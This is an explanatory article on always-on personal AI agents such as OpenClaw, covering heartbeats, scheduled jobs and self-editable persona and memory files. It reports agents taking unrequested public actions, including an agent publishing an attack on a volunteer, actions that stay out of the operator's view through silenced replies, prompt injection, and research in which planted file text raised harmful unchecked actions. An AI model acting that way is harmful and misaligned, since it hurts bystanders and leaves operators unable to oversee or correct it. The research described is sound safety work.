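# Always-on personal AI agents that act in public without being asked

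## What an always-on personal agent is

An always-on personal agent is a program that connects a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to one person's chat apps, files and online accounts, and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. The person who installs and runs it is its operator. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, the agent can also use tools to send emails, edit files, run commands or post to websites. Either a message or a timer can start it, so it may do these things at any hour, in response to something its operator wrote weeks earlier or without any prompting from the operator.

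The best-known agent of this sort is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger.

### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 as a way to reach a language model through WhatsApp. In OpenClaw's renaming post, he lists its successive names as "WhatsApp Relay", Clawd, Moltbot and OpenClaw. Clawd was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers politely objected to it. The software was also called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, before it became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Articles from those weeks use all of these names for essentially the same program.

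OpenClaw spread just as quickly. By the last renaming, Steinberger counted over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and 2 million visitors in a single week; the blog entry *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) reproduced those figures on 30 January. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a late-January post on the forum Hacker News started the rush, and hobbyists bought Mac Mini computers to run their agents around the clock. In the same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment while humans watch. By mid-February, the owner of the domain AI.com was promoting a product built on OpenClaw with a Super Bowl commercial, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026)). OpenClaw had 373,000 stars in May, according to *OpenClaw*,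 a page in an online guide to AI agents.

These numbers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of use. Starring a project only bookmarks it. When OpenClaw announced its new foundation in July 2026, it reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week but didn't define a claw or explain the count. None of these figures shows how many agents run unattended with a working login to somebody's email, which is the number that matters most here.

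Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger had been running the project at a loss of up to $10,000 a month. According to Fortune, he kept going partly because he saw agents do things he had not programmed, such as checking on his well-being after surgery without being asked. So this kind of initiative was part of the appeal from early on. On 15 February he announced that he was moving to OpenAI. On his blog, steipete.me, he wrote that the next goal was an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would take a lot more thought about safety.

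OpenClaw now belongs to a US nonprofit with paid staff, and OpenAI is among its major donors. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Microsoft and NVIDIA have both built products on the code. Public interest has fallen well below its March peak, as Franzen (2026) observed in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* when version 2.0 came out at the end of August. That version was aimed more at companies, with shared sessions, role-based permissions and stronger approval controls. OpenClaw's October release notes, *v2026.10.1*, list further changes to chat, the native apps and scheduled automations. Much of the evidence about agents acting in public comes from the rougher versions of early 2026.

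### One turn, from message to reply

Suppose an operator, Ines, runs a small bookshop and has given her agent a login to the shop's email account. She messages it on Telegram to ask whether the proofs have come from the printer and, if they haven't, whether it could follow up with the printer.

Her message goes first to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes this as a single long-lived process that holds all the messaging connections on a machine, from WhatsApp and Telegram to Slack, Signal and a web chat. The gateway works out which session the message belongs to. A session is a running transcript that successive exchanges share until it is reset. The gateway then starts a turn, which is one run of the model from receiving a context to finishing with a reply. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the order as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, reply and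 saving. Turns within a session run one at a time so that their entries don't get mixed up in the transcript, and later messages either wait in a queue or join the turn under way.

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls context assembly "the most consequential engineering decision in any agentic system", which seems right, because the model has no memory between calls and the software has to supply the context each time. OpenClaw combines its base instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the operator's workspace files (plain-text files of instructions and memory), the transcript so far and the new message. If the transcript has grown too long, a summary replaces the older part. OpenClaw also includes a short list of installed skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks, and the model can open one in full if it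 seems relevant. A request Ines typed a minute ago and a sentence she pasted into a workspace file in March both reach the model in the same input.

The model then produces either text for the operator or a structured request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In Ines's case, the model first requests a search of the inbox, which turns up no proofs, and then an email to the printer. After that it writes a line of text ("No proofs yet, I've written to ask"), the gateway delivers it to Telegram, and the software saves the transcript. The loop can repeat many more times than this. In the May 2026 documentation, the default time limit for a single turn was 48 hours.

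The agent sent the email to the printer as a tool call in the middle of the loop, before Ines had heard anything back. The reply she reads on her phone is a separate output of the turn, and there may not be one. If the model ends with a fixed marker meaning "no reply", OpenClaw filters it out and nothing appears in the chat. An agent can therefore write to a stranger and leave its operator with nothing to read except a transcript she would have to think to open.

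The base instructions include a short safety passage that discourages the model from seeking power or bypassing oversight. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes this passage as advisory. Enforcement has to come from software outside the model, such as limits on tools or an approval gate that holds an action until a person allows it. The operator can switch these safeguards off.

### The workspace files

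Most of the differences between OpenClaw agents come from a folder of text files. The list below follows OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* as of November 2026 and adds two files from earlier versions that appear often in accounts of the first half of that year.

- AGENTS.md: working rules, including how to use memory and when to ask the operator first.
- SOUL.md: the agent's persona, tone and boundaries.
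- USER.md: the operator's preferences, relationships and current projects.
- IDENTITY.md: the agent's name, "vibe" and emoji.
- MEMORY.md: long-term facts and decisions, for private sessions and not for group chats.
- memory/: a folder of daily logs, one dated file per day.
- BOOT.md: an optional checklist for when the gateway starts up.
- BOOTSTRAP.md: a one-time script for the agent's first run.
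- skills/: a folder of skills for this workspace.
- TOOLS.md (older versions): notes on local tools, now a section of AGENTS.md.
- HEARTBEAT.md (older versions): things to check on each heartbeat, a recurring turn that the gateway's timer starts.

None of this is code, and OpenClaw's guide to the agent runtime describes the main files as user-editable. The agent can edit them too, with the same tools it uses on any other file. The folder is only the default working directory. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which confines the tools to a closed-off area, the agent can reach files elsewhere on the machine.

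Accounts differ slightly on how the files reach the model. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, reports that the software inserts AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, and that the agent opens SOUL.md and MEMORY.md itself, following instructions in AGENTS.md. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, the software inserts all of them and cuts any that are too long. The official documentation is safer to rely on, but the difference matters little in practice, since either way the persona is normally in the context before the agent does much.

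OpenClaw is one of many agents with a similar design. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe a shared "Claw" pattern of lasting memory, tool use and chat-app connections in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). Among the variants, NanoClaw isolates the agent in a container, ZeroClaw is a lightweight version written in the programming language Rust, and IronClaw prioritizes security, with encrypted storage and sandboxed tools. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a separate but similar project. According to Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*, one background process connects the chat platforms, keeps the sessions and runs scheduled jobs. What follows about OpenClaw will often apply to these other agents, though not in every setting or default.

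### Three grades of prompting

An unprompted public action is one that an agent takes without a specific request from its operator and that other people can see. "Specific" is hard to apply because operators write down many general wishes for these agents, so an agent can do roughly what its operator asked for without having been asked for that particular act. It helps to separate three grades, illustrated here with Ines's agent and its email account.

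- Grade one, a requested act. The operator asked for this act. Ines tells the agent to chase the printer, and it emails the printer.
- Grade two, a covered act. Nobody asked for this act, but a standing instruction covers acts of its kind. Ines's AGENTS.md contains the line "deal with routine supplier email". Overnight a distributor proposes a later delivery date, and the agent writes back to accept.
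- Grade three, an uninstructed act. There was no request, and no standing instruction applies. While sorting the inbox the agent comes across a newsletter that gives the wrong year for a novel, and it emails the editor a correction.

Covered and uninstructed acts both count as unprompted. Requested acts do not, however foolish the request.

The grade does not depend on what started the turn. If Ines asks on Monday for a birthday email to go to her sister on Friday, the email is a requested act even though a timer starts Friday's turn. She might also ask only for a summary of the inbox, and the agent might write that letter to the newsletter's editor as well. Her message started that turn but did not call for the letter.

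In a prompt injection, someone plants text in an email or web page, hoping the model will follow it as if the operator had written it. Steinberger described this in his renaming post as an unsolved problem across the industry. If Ines's agent forwards her invoices because a stranger's email told it to, the stranger prompted the act, but it is uninstructed as far as Ines is concerned.

Most disputed cases fall in grade two, which is more or less what one should expect from the design. OpenClaw's documentation calls persistent instructions in workspace files "standing orders", and people write them in broad terms because the appeal is not having to spell out each errand. Ines, who has a shop window to fill by Saturday, would say that accepting a late delivery is obviously not "routine supplier email", but someone reading her file afterwards could fairly say that it is. The matplotlib incident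 of February 2026, in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code, involves the same question with much more at stake.

Agents on Moltbook sometimes acted on very little instruction. *Agents Unleashed* reports that users directed over a million agents to open accounts there within about a week, so the sign-ups were requested. But the article attributes what the agents did on the site partly to prompts and partly to only the descriptions in their default memory files. If an agent posts a manifesto because its file describes it as a curious, independent thinker, a standing instruction covers that post only in the loosest sense.

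It also matters who wrote the sentence. The operator may have typed it, it may have come from the default template or a stranger's skill, or the agent may have added it to its own files. In each case, the sentence belongs in grade two if it covers the act. The operator is less responsible for a line she never read than for one she wrote, though she did choose to run the agent.

Grade three is hard to establish. According to its introduction on the lab's page, Mira, one of the Bau Lab's agents, cold-emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. Mira may have done this without instruction, but the emails could just as well have followed from a line about getting to know the team, and the introduction doesn't include what Mira's files contained at the time. To show that an act is grade three, someone has to read the transcript, any skill the agent had opened and the workspace files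 as they stood that day, and find no sentence that covers the act. By default, the model can see up to 60,000 characters of those workspace files.

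## How scheduled wake-ups start work without a user message

A language model runs only when a program calls it. A chatbot calls the model when the user sends a message. OpenClaw's gateway also calls it on a timer, and for most of 2026 it had two ways of doing this. A heartbeat is a recurring turn in the operator's main session, intended for general checks. A cron job is a task with its own schedule and instructions, such as a news summary at seven every morning. The heartbeat was on by default, but cron jobs exist only if the operator or the agent creates them.

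### A heartbeat at half past two in the morning

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the fullest account of the mechanism, as it worked in July 2026. Suppose Ines, the bookseller with an agent on her email account, leaves her gateway running overnight with that month's default settings.

By default, the timer goes off every 30 minutes, or every hour for operators who connect to Anthropic's models with certain logins, including one reused from Anthropic's command-line tool. Operators can set a different interval or enter `0m` to turn heartbeats off. Heartbeats continue overnight unless the operator sets active hours. If a cron job is running or the main session is busy, the gateway postpones the heartbeat and tries again later. At 2:30 nothing else is running, so the heartbeat goes ahead.

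The gateway then sends the model a fixed prompt in the place where a message from Ines would normally go. The prompt instructs the model to read HEARTBEAT.md if the file exists, to follow it strictly, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The base instructions include a section on heartbeats, which gives the model some basis for distinguishing the timer's message from one of hers. But Zhang and colleagues, who tested the version of 24 January, describe the model as effectively processing the timer's message like any other user message. This matters because developers train these models to act on what users ask.

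OpenClaw's sample HEARTBEAT.md has three lines: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the operator if it's daytime and nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked. Ines's file has only the inbox line, but the model also receives the rest of its usual context unless she has chosen lighter settings.

During an overnight heartbeat, the model searches the inbox, finds the distributor's email and replies to accept the new date, relying on her line about routine supplier email. A heartbeat is a full turn, so the loop of tool calls works as it does in the afternoon, except that the default time limit is ten minutes.

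The turn ends with the model's reply. If the reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK, the gateway removes the marker and discards the remaining text if it is 300 characters or shorter. The model might write "Accepted the distributor's new date. HEARTBEAT_OK", and Ines would receive nothing. OpenClaw tells the model to omit the marker when it has something to report, and a careful model would do so here. But the documented rule depends on the marker and the length of the text, not on whether the model sent any email during the turn. The web interface also hides heartbeat prompts and replies that contain only the marker, although the session transcript may still contain them.

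### Empty and missing checklists

An operator can quiet the heartbeat by emptying HEARTBEAT.md, but not by deleting it. If the file contains only blank lines, headings, comments or unfilled checklist items, the gateway skips the run without calling the model, which saves money. The heartbeat still runs if the file is missing, and in OpenClaw's words, "the model decides what to do".

Presumably the thinking is that an operator who leaves a checklist empty has nothing to check, while a missing file could mean anything. The result is still odd, because the model gets the least instruction and the most discretion when the file is missing. It has to work out what needs attention from the other workspace files and the transcript.

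The instructions were even looser at the start of the year. On 7 January, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the default prompt mentioned HEARTBEAT.md, followed by "Consider outstanding tasks" and "Checkup sometimes on your human". OpenClaw had adopted the strict wording by late April, but the July documentation still explained both old phrases as if they were in the default prompt. The January wording may partly explain why the agent asked after Steinberger's health, since at least one version of his software told agents to check up on their humans.

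The late-April version also accepted a `tasks:` block in HEARTBEAT.md. Each task has a name, an interval and a prompt, so one file can hold an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar check every two hours. At each wake-up, the gateway sends the model only the tasks that are due, along with any other text in the file. If no tasks are due, it skips the model call.

### What the target setting controls

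The `target` setting, the easiest heartbeat setting to misread, controls only where the gateway delivers the reply text at the end of a turn. OpenClaw defines "none", the default in July, to mean that the heartbeat still runs but the gateway does not deliver the reply to any outside channel. With "last", the reply goes to the channel the operator used most recently, and the operator can also name a channel. The setting does not affect messages the agent sends through tool calls earlier in the turn, such as the email to the distributor.

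The July list of heartbeat settings supports this reading. It has fields for the model, the session, the time limit and the hours of the day, but none for which tools the turn may use. Any general limits the operator has set on the agent's tools should still apply. OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* specifies that one kind of heartbeat, a follow-up that the software inferred from conversation, runs without tools. Ordinary heartbeats had no such restriction.

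The "none" setting stops the heartbeat's reports but not the agent's actions. An operator who uses it to avoid annoying messages will know less about what the agent is doing, while the agent can do as much as before. Setting `directPolicy: "block"` similarly suppresses direct messages while the turn still runs. Turning off all three display options (acknowledgments, alerts and status indicators) makes the gateway skip the run entirely, though this would be hard to guess from their names.

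The "last" option, which was the default in OpenClaw's 16 January revision of the same page, sends a heartbeat's reply to the channel the operator used last. That channel may be a group chat, so the reply could itself be a public act, even without a tool call.

These settings change, so statements about them need dates. In July, a heartbeat ran even if its reply had no destination. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, from late November, announces the removal of a rule that skipped such runs. OpenClaw seems to have added that rule after July and removed it by the end of November.

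### Cron jobs

Cron jobs give the operator more control over what a wake-up is for. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, from May, describes a scheduler that runs inside the gateway process, not the model. The gateway saves each job to disk, so the schedule isn't lost in a restart. A job can run once, at a fixed interval, or on a pattern such as every weekday at six.

The operator also chooses which session each job uses. A main-session job adds a short text to that session as a system event and can wake the heartbeat to handle it. An isolated job starts with a fresh transcript and can send its result to a named channel. Other jobs can keep their own session between runs, which suits tasks such as a weekly report that builds on the previous one.

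According to OpenClaw's comparison in August, cron jobs, by then called "automations", ran at exact times and always left an entry in the log of background tasks. Heartbeats ran at approximate times and were never recorded in that log. An overnight email would therefore have been easier to trace if a cron job had sent it.

Some operators use scheduled jobs to publish. The blogger d4sw4r lists generating and publishing blog posts among the uses of OpenClaw's scheduler and adds "like this one!" The blogger has asked for posts in general, but the model supplies the specific claims and wording, so each post falls somewhere between a requested act and a covered one.

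According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, from September, the software also tells the model in an isolated job that nobody is present to clarify or approve, and that its final reply must be the finished product, not a plan or a request for input. This is sensible for a morning news summary, where a question would be useless. It fits less well with a line in AGENTS.md about asking the operator first. A job's own instructions can override the rule against requesting input by deliberately calling for a question, and if the software requires approval for a command, the run waits for an answer.

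Jobs can also run later than planned. By default, the gateway catches up on recurring jobs it missed while offline, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*. If Ines shuts her laptop on Friday, Saturday's supplier check may run when she opens it on Monday.

### Turns that the agent schedules for itself

The agent can use the scheduler too. By February, OpenClaw's cron documentation described tool calls equivalent to the operator's typed commands, so the model could create a job in the middle of a turn.

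Suppose Ines asks about her proofs on a Monday. After emailing the printer, the model also creates a one-off job for ten o'clock on Tuesday with the prompt "Check whether the printer has replied. If not, chase again." On Tuesday the gateway sends the model that prompt, which Ines didn't write and may never have seen. If there is still no reply, the model can send another email and create another job for Wednesday.

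Most people would say Tuesday's email was requested, because it follows closely from Monday's question. It is harder to say that about a fourth reminder, and the printer may object to it.

Work can also start from HEARTBEAT.md. In July, OpenClaw said the agent can update this file, "Yes - if you ask it to", and suggested an optional line telling the agent to replace a stale checklist. The agent is expected to wait until it is asked, but nothing enforces this, because it can edit the file like any other in the workspace. Any line the agent adds is sent to the model at every heartbeat until someone removes it.

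OpenClaw later limited what self-scheduled jobs could do. From v2026.8.1, according to OpenClaw's release notes, connected tools keep only the authority that the scheduler captured when someone created or reauthorized the job. By September, a job created by an agent could use only the tools available in the turn that created it, and the agent could not add to that list later. These limits prevent a job from gaining new powers while it waits, but a job created in a turn that could send email can still send email when it runs.

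### How small chances add up

An agent presumably finds nothing to do on most heartbeats, but at 48 a day, it has 1,440 of them in a 30-day month.

Let p be the chance that a single turn includes an unrequested public act. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the turns are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n of them without such an act is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 30-day month this gives:

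| Chance per turn (p) | A heartbeat every 30 minutes | A heartbeat every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 76% | 51% |
| 0.0001 | 13% | 7% |

Both values of p are invented to illustrate how repetition works and are not estimates of what OpenClaw agents do. The count of 1,440 is a maximum, since the gateway skips some runs and active hours remove others.

An operator can't learn much about p by watching the agent, either. A month without an incident rules out only values above about 0.002 at the 95% confidence level. If p were 0.001, roughly one operator in four would see no incidents in the first month and might conclude that the agent never causes any.

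Independence is an assumption too, and probably a poor one. One agent's heartbeats share the same files, model and usually transcript, so whatever leads to an unrequested act in one turn is likely to be there in the next. Suppose one agent in ten has a badly worded checklist that gives it a p of 0.01, and the other nine never do anything unrequested. The average is still 0.001, but only about 10% of agents would have an incident in a given month, rather than 76%, and each of those would have about 14.

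### Agents that mostly waited for instructions

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, is the best evidence against worrying too much about this. In February 2026, the team gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, chat access and largely unrestricted tools, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

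The researchers expected the agents to use heartbeats and cron jobs to pursue longer goals. An agent setting up an email account could have put the remaining steps in HEARTBEAT.md and worked through them at each half-hourly heartbeat. The agents rarely or never did this, and instead asked their operators for detailed instructions. Ash did so even though an operator had told it to act autonomously. The agents seldom created cron jobs unless an operator directed them to.

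Software faults may partly explain this. Cron jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February fixed the errors. Before then, a person frequently had to notice the failure and either restart the job or tell the agent to check its email. The agents' tendency not to schedule work seems to have been more general, since Shapira and colleagues report it for the study as a whole.

This finding has limited reach because it comes from six agents and two models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the researchers were looking for weaknesses, not measuring rates. It also applies more to self-scheduling than to the default heartbeat. An agent has to take some initiative to create a job, but the gateway starts a heartbeat regardless, and Ines's overnight email required only a checklist and a loosely worded rule.

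One episode from the study is consistent with correlated turns. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. They took several days to get the instruction right, first having the agent devise its own way of tracking replies and eventually restricting it to unread messages.

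The study may also explain Mira's cold emails to the lab. At the start of the evaluation, the researchers gave the agents the names of lab members and told them to send greetings. If Mira's emails were those greetings, the researchers had requested them, even if the recipients were surprised.

### From heartbeats to automations

OpenClaw reworked scheduling several times during 2026, and a guide from January describes a noticeably different program from the one available in November.

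| | January | Late April to July | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default interval | 30 minutes | 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins | 30 minutes, unless the model provider sets another |
| Instructions | HEARTBEAT.md, outstanding tasks and checking on the operator | HEARTBEAT.md, followed strictly | An editable prompt belonging to the job |
| Checklist | HEARTBEAT.md | HEARTBEAT.md, with optional timed tasks | Notes stored with the job |
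| Quiet reply | HEARTBEAT_OK | HEARTBEAT_OK | NO_REPLY |
| Default delivery | Last channel used | None | Direct message to the operator |

Isolated heartbeats were available by late April. Normally a heartbeat shares a transcript with the operator's conversations, so something the agent reads at night can affect its answers the next day. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem, known as memory pollution. The `isolatedSession` setting, which was off by default, starts each heartbeat without that history but leaves the agent its tools. OpenClaw recommended the setting mainly to cut costs, since it reduces a run from around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to between 2,000 and 5,000.

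OpenClaw added inferred commitments as an opt-in feature in v2026.4.29, according to the changelog copied by changelogs-info (2026). After a conversation, OpenClaw made a hidden model call to find occasions to follow up. If the operator mentioned a job interview, the agent might ask the next day how it went. It sent at most three follow-ups a day per session, unless the operator changed the limit, and waited at least one heartbeat interval before sending anything. These turns had no tools, so the agent could ask an unexpected question but couldn't send an email. OpenClaw removed the experiment in v2026.8.1 and told users to create explicit automations instead.

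The same release grouped scheduled work under the name "automations" and kept the old cron commands working. OpenClaw then phased out the heartbeat. In August, it still recommended the heartbeat for checking an inbox every half hour. By October, OpenClaw's *Automation* recommended an ordinary automation for that job and described the heartbeat as a monitor running on the same scheduler. By late November, OpenClaw had retired heartbeat monitors. An upgrade tool converts each one into an ordinary job, imports the contents of HEARTBEAT.md where it can, and archives the original. The software no longer reads that file when it runs.

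This is mostly an improvement for operators, who can see the check in a list, read its history, edit its prompt, and disable or delete it like any other job. The agent can still rewrite a job's stored notes while that job is running, but this gives it no access to other jobs.

OpenClaw still checks proactively by default. On first setup, it creates an enabled job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. The job skips a run if its notes are explicitly empty but goes ahead if they are missing, just as the heartbeat did with its file. If the operator deletes the job, it stays deleted. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a different design for Hermes Agent, in which a heartbeat belongs to the chat where someone set it up, and several missed intervals produce one turn instead of a backlog. There too, the prompt reaches the model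 as an ordinary user message.

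## Persona and memory files the agent can rewrite

Because the model has no memory of its own, an OpenClaw agent's recognizable manner, and its knowledge that the printer closes on Wednesdays, come from text that the software supplies afresh each time. The agent can rewrite most of that text. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, sort it by the job it does:

| Kind | Files | Contents |
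|---|---|---|
| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | Persona, values, facts about the operator, working rules |
| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | Learned facts, preferences and habits |
| Capability | The skills folder | Instructions and scripts for particular tasks |

Identity and knowledge overlap. A line such as "Ines likes suppliers to get a quick answer" could go in USER.md, MEMORY.md or SOUL.md, probably with much the same effect. Capability is more distinct, because a skill can include scripts that run on the machine without the model reading them.

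### The default SOUL.md

OpenClaw puts a finished SOUL.md in a new workspace, so an agent has a persona even if its operator never writes one. The late November 2026 version of the *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It then lists five short "core truths": help without filler phrases, have opinions, look for an answer before asking, earn trust through competence, and behave like a guest in somebody's life. It also sets a few boundaries on private information, half-finished replies and group chats, followed by a note on tone.

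The last part of SOUL.md contains instructions about memory and the file itself. Each session starts fresh, and the workspace files are the agent's memory, which it should read and update. If the agent changes SOUL.md, it should tell the user. The closing note begins "This file is yours to evolve". An agent that rewrites its own persona is therefore following a standing instruction that came with the software and that many operators have presumably never read.

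Nothing in the template enforces the request to tell the user. Suppose Ines's agent rewrites SOUL.md during an overnight heartbeat and mentions this in its reply. With July's default delivery setting, the reply goes to no outside channel, so Ines doesn't see it, even though the agent has arguably done what the file asks. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private repository under git, a program that records versions of files, and it sets one up automatically for a new workspace if git is installed. Ines could then compare this week's persona with last month's, if somebody saves the versions and she thinks to look.

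OpenClaw also changed the template's wording on public acts. The July version told agents to be careful with "external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)" and added, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." By late November, OpenClaw had removed the line about doubt, and the instruction was "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". The newer wording seems better, because a model can be confidently wrong, and then a rule about doubt never applies, but a transcript usually shows whether anybody asked. The newer wording still doesn't settle what an agent should do when a general request covers the act. Ines, for example, did in a way ask her agent to handle routine supplier email.

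In May, OpenClaw inserted SOUL.md into the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) on every turn, so an edit could take effect at the next heartbeat. The sub-agents that an agent starts to help with larger tasks received only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. If an operator wrote "never post in my name" only in SOUL.md, the sub-agents didn't receive that rule.

Hermes Agent gives the file even more prominence. According to Nous Research, Hermes scans SOUL.md for patterns typical of prompt injection, then puts it first in the system prompt, where it completely replaces the built-in identity.

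### Tone in one file, rules in another

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, from May, recommends using SOUL.md for tone, opinions, brevity, humor, boundaries and "default level of bluntness". It warns operators against including life stories, changelogs, long passages about vibes or a "security policy dump", and puts working rules in AGENTS.md.

Keeping the persona and the working rules in separate files is reasonable advice, since short files are easier to check. But separating them doesn't prevent conflicts, because the model receives both as text in the same prompt and has to reconcile them. A persona that calls for strong opinions will conflict with a rule that calls for checking first when somebody is rude to the agent in public. OpenClaw's own template doesn't keep the two separate, as its persona file includes a working rule about public actions.

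The guide also includes the "Molty prompt", which an operator can paste into the chat to have the agent rewrite SOUL.md. It calls for firm opinions, brevity, occasional swearing and a willingness to point out the operator's mistakes. It also tells the agent to delete any rule that "could appear in an employee handbook".

Asking before sending something out in the firm's name is the kind of rule employee handbooks contain, so an agent that took the prompt literally could delete the template's line about external actions along with the empty rules. OpenClaw presumably meant only the empty rules, since its examples of bad rules include "maintain professionalism at all times" and it reminds operators that the tone must still suit public replies. Even so, it kept the deletion rule in its July revision of the guide.

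### What changes when the persona changes

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the file. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live Moltbook site for a week and woke each about 400 times. One agent had the default files, four had new SOUL.md files, four ran on different models, and four had new AGENTS.md files that varied their autonomy and memory. All but the four in the model comparison ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

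The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment. The others ranged much more widely when the persona varied than when anything else did:

| What the researchers varied | Tersest agent, average words | Wordiest agent, average words |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 9 | 261 |
| Model | 96 | 216 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 | 93 |

Some of this is unsurprising, since Oracle, the nine-word agent, had an instruction in its file to speak rarely. Contrarian, whose file made it a debater, used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, against 11 for the default agent, although the count included everyday words such as "but" and "actually". Each configuration had only one agent. The wake-up message for the persona agents also included an explicit instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which must have strengthened the file's effect.

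The study couldn't show whether a persona makes an agent more likely to post without being asked, because all thirteen agents shared a HEARTBEAT.md file with an instruction to comment on three posts in every session. They differed in how they did this.

A smaller experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) found less of an effect. It reran five agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without a SOUL.md and with a system prompt cut down to little more than the location of the workspace. After 30 hours in an island world, the agents showed no clear difference in the range of activities they took up, though they still had their memory files.

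Wang and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt that the persona file mostly settles an agent's manner while the model and the surroundings settle what it does, although that would explain both results. They connected OpenClaw to live Gmail and Stripe accounts and tested twelve kinds of harm, such as leaked private data and lost money. With clean files, the four models they tried carried out the harmful action without checking first in 24.6% of cases on average. That rate rose to 64.3% when misleading text was planted in the identity files, and to 74.4% when it was planted in memory. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but identity edits still raised its rate from 10% to 33%.

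Identity in this taxonomy also includes USER.md and AGENTS.md, so the result isn't about SOUL.md alone. The researchers wrote the misleading text on purpose, so their figures are evidence of what a bad edit can do but don't measure how often an agent makes one by itself.

### From reaction to edit to next session

The worry about self-editing is that an agent can reinforce its own behavior without its owner taking part. Suppose Ines's agent sends the distributor a curt email about the late delivery, and the distributor apologizes and offers a discount. At the next heartbeat, the agent reads the apology and adds a line to SOUL.md: "Be blunt with suppliers. It works." From then on, that line is in the context whenever the agent writes to anyone, including a printer who has done nothing wrong. If the printer backs down too, the agent may strengthen the line.

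Each step in this story is possible with OpenClaw's software as shipped. Bau Lab describes its agents as able to "read, edit, and extend" any of the files that define them. *Autoreflection* (2026) traces the same feedback paths through the context window, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, and other agents' replies, and notes that the revisions may come from the agent, its sub-agents, its owner or an attacker. When Wang and colleagues sent legitimate requests to update identity and memory files, all four models made the change every time. An instruction to wait for the owner's approval blocked most of the planted text, but it also blocked at least 87% of the legitimate updates.

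There is much less evidence on how often agents edit SOUL.md without a request. Bau Lab writes that after a week a new agent has acquired "opinions about AI identity" and a feud with a sibling agent, but this describes only a few agents and doesn't separate edits to SOUL.md from the other things they wrote. *Autoreflection* concludes that such self-revision "is now common", but it infers this from what the agents can do. It also notes that most of them run on home devices and in private cloud containers, where outsiders can't see them.

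### Do values drift over many edits?

This is still a conjecture. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues for it by calculating that an agent whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in each generation will have lost about 40% of it after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.99^50 is about 0.605, but the argument depends on every edit lowering compliance. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower compliance by 1%, the average change after 50 edits would be close to zero, and most agents would end up within about 7% of where they started.

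The main question is whether something pushes the edits in one direction, as reactions to the agent's posts might. If provocative posts draw more replies, and an agent treats replies as success, its edits could all make it more provocative. Wilson and colleagues could have tested this in their setting, but they withheld write access to SOUL.md to keep the personas stable and left self-editing agents to future work. They did so because they regard the matplotlib agent as a documented case of personality drift, but that interpretation depends on who wrote which lines of its SOUL.md.

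*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let 25 characters revise their own personas in a simulated desert where water was scarce. Each character ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had a fixed original "soul file" and a current version that it could revise once it had accumulated enough important memories. The researchers tested three thresholds for this, in runs of 40 time steps. Across the 75 resulting trajectories, only eight characters revised themselves, with five at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest.

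The small overall change was toward restraint. The characters written as ruthless gained a net four rules protecting other people, and the most helpful ones had no net change. This is the opposite of what people fear. However, it may only reflect the model's training to be helpful and harmless, and the study had no comparison group without personas. Ng and colleagues also stress that an edited self-description doesn't show that an agent's values or conduct have changed.

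In a separate set of longer runs, about a quarter of the 111 rules that characters added warned against self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." That sounds admirable for a character in a desert, but an agent with access to somebody's email and the same rule in its SOUL.md could treat it as a reason to send emails.

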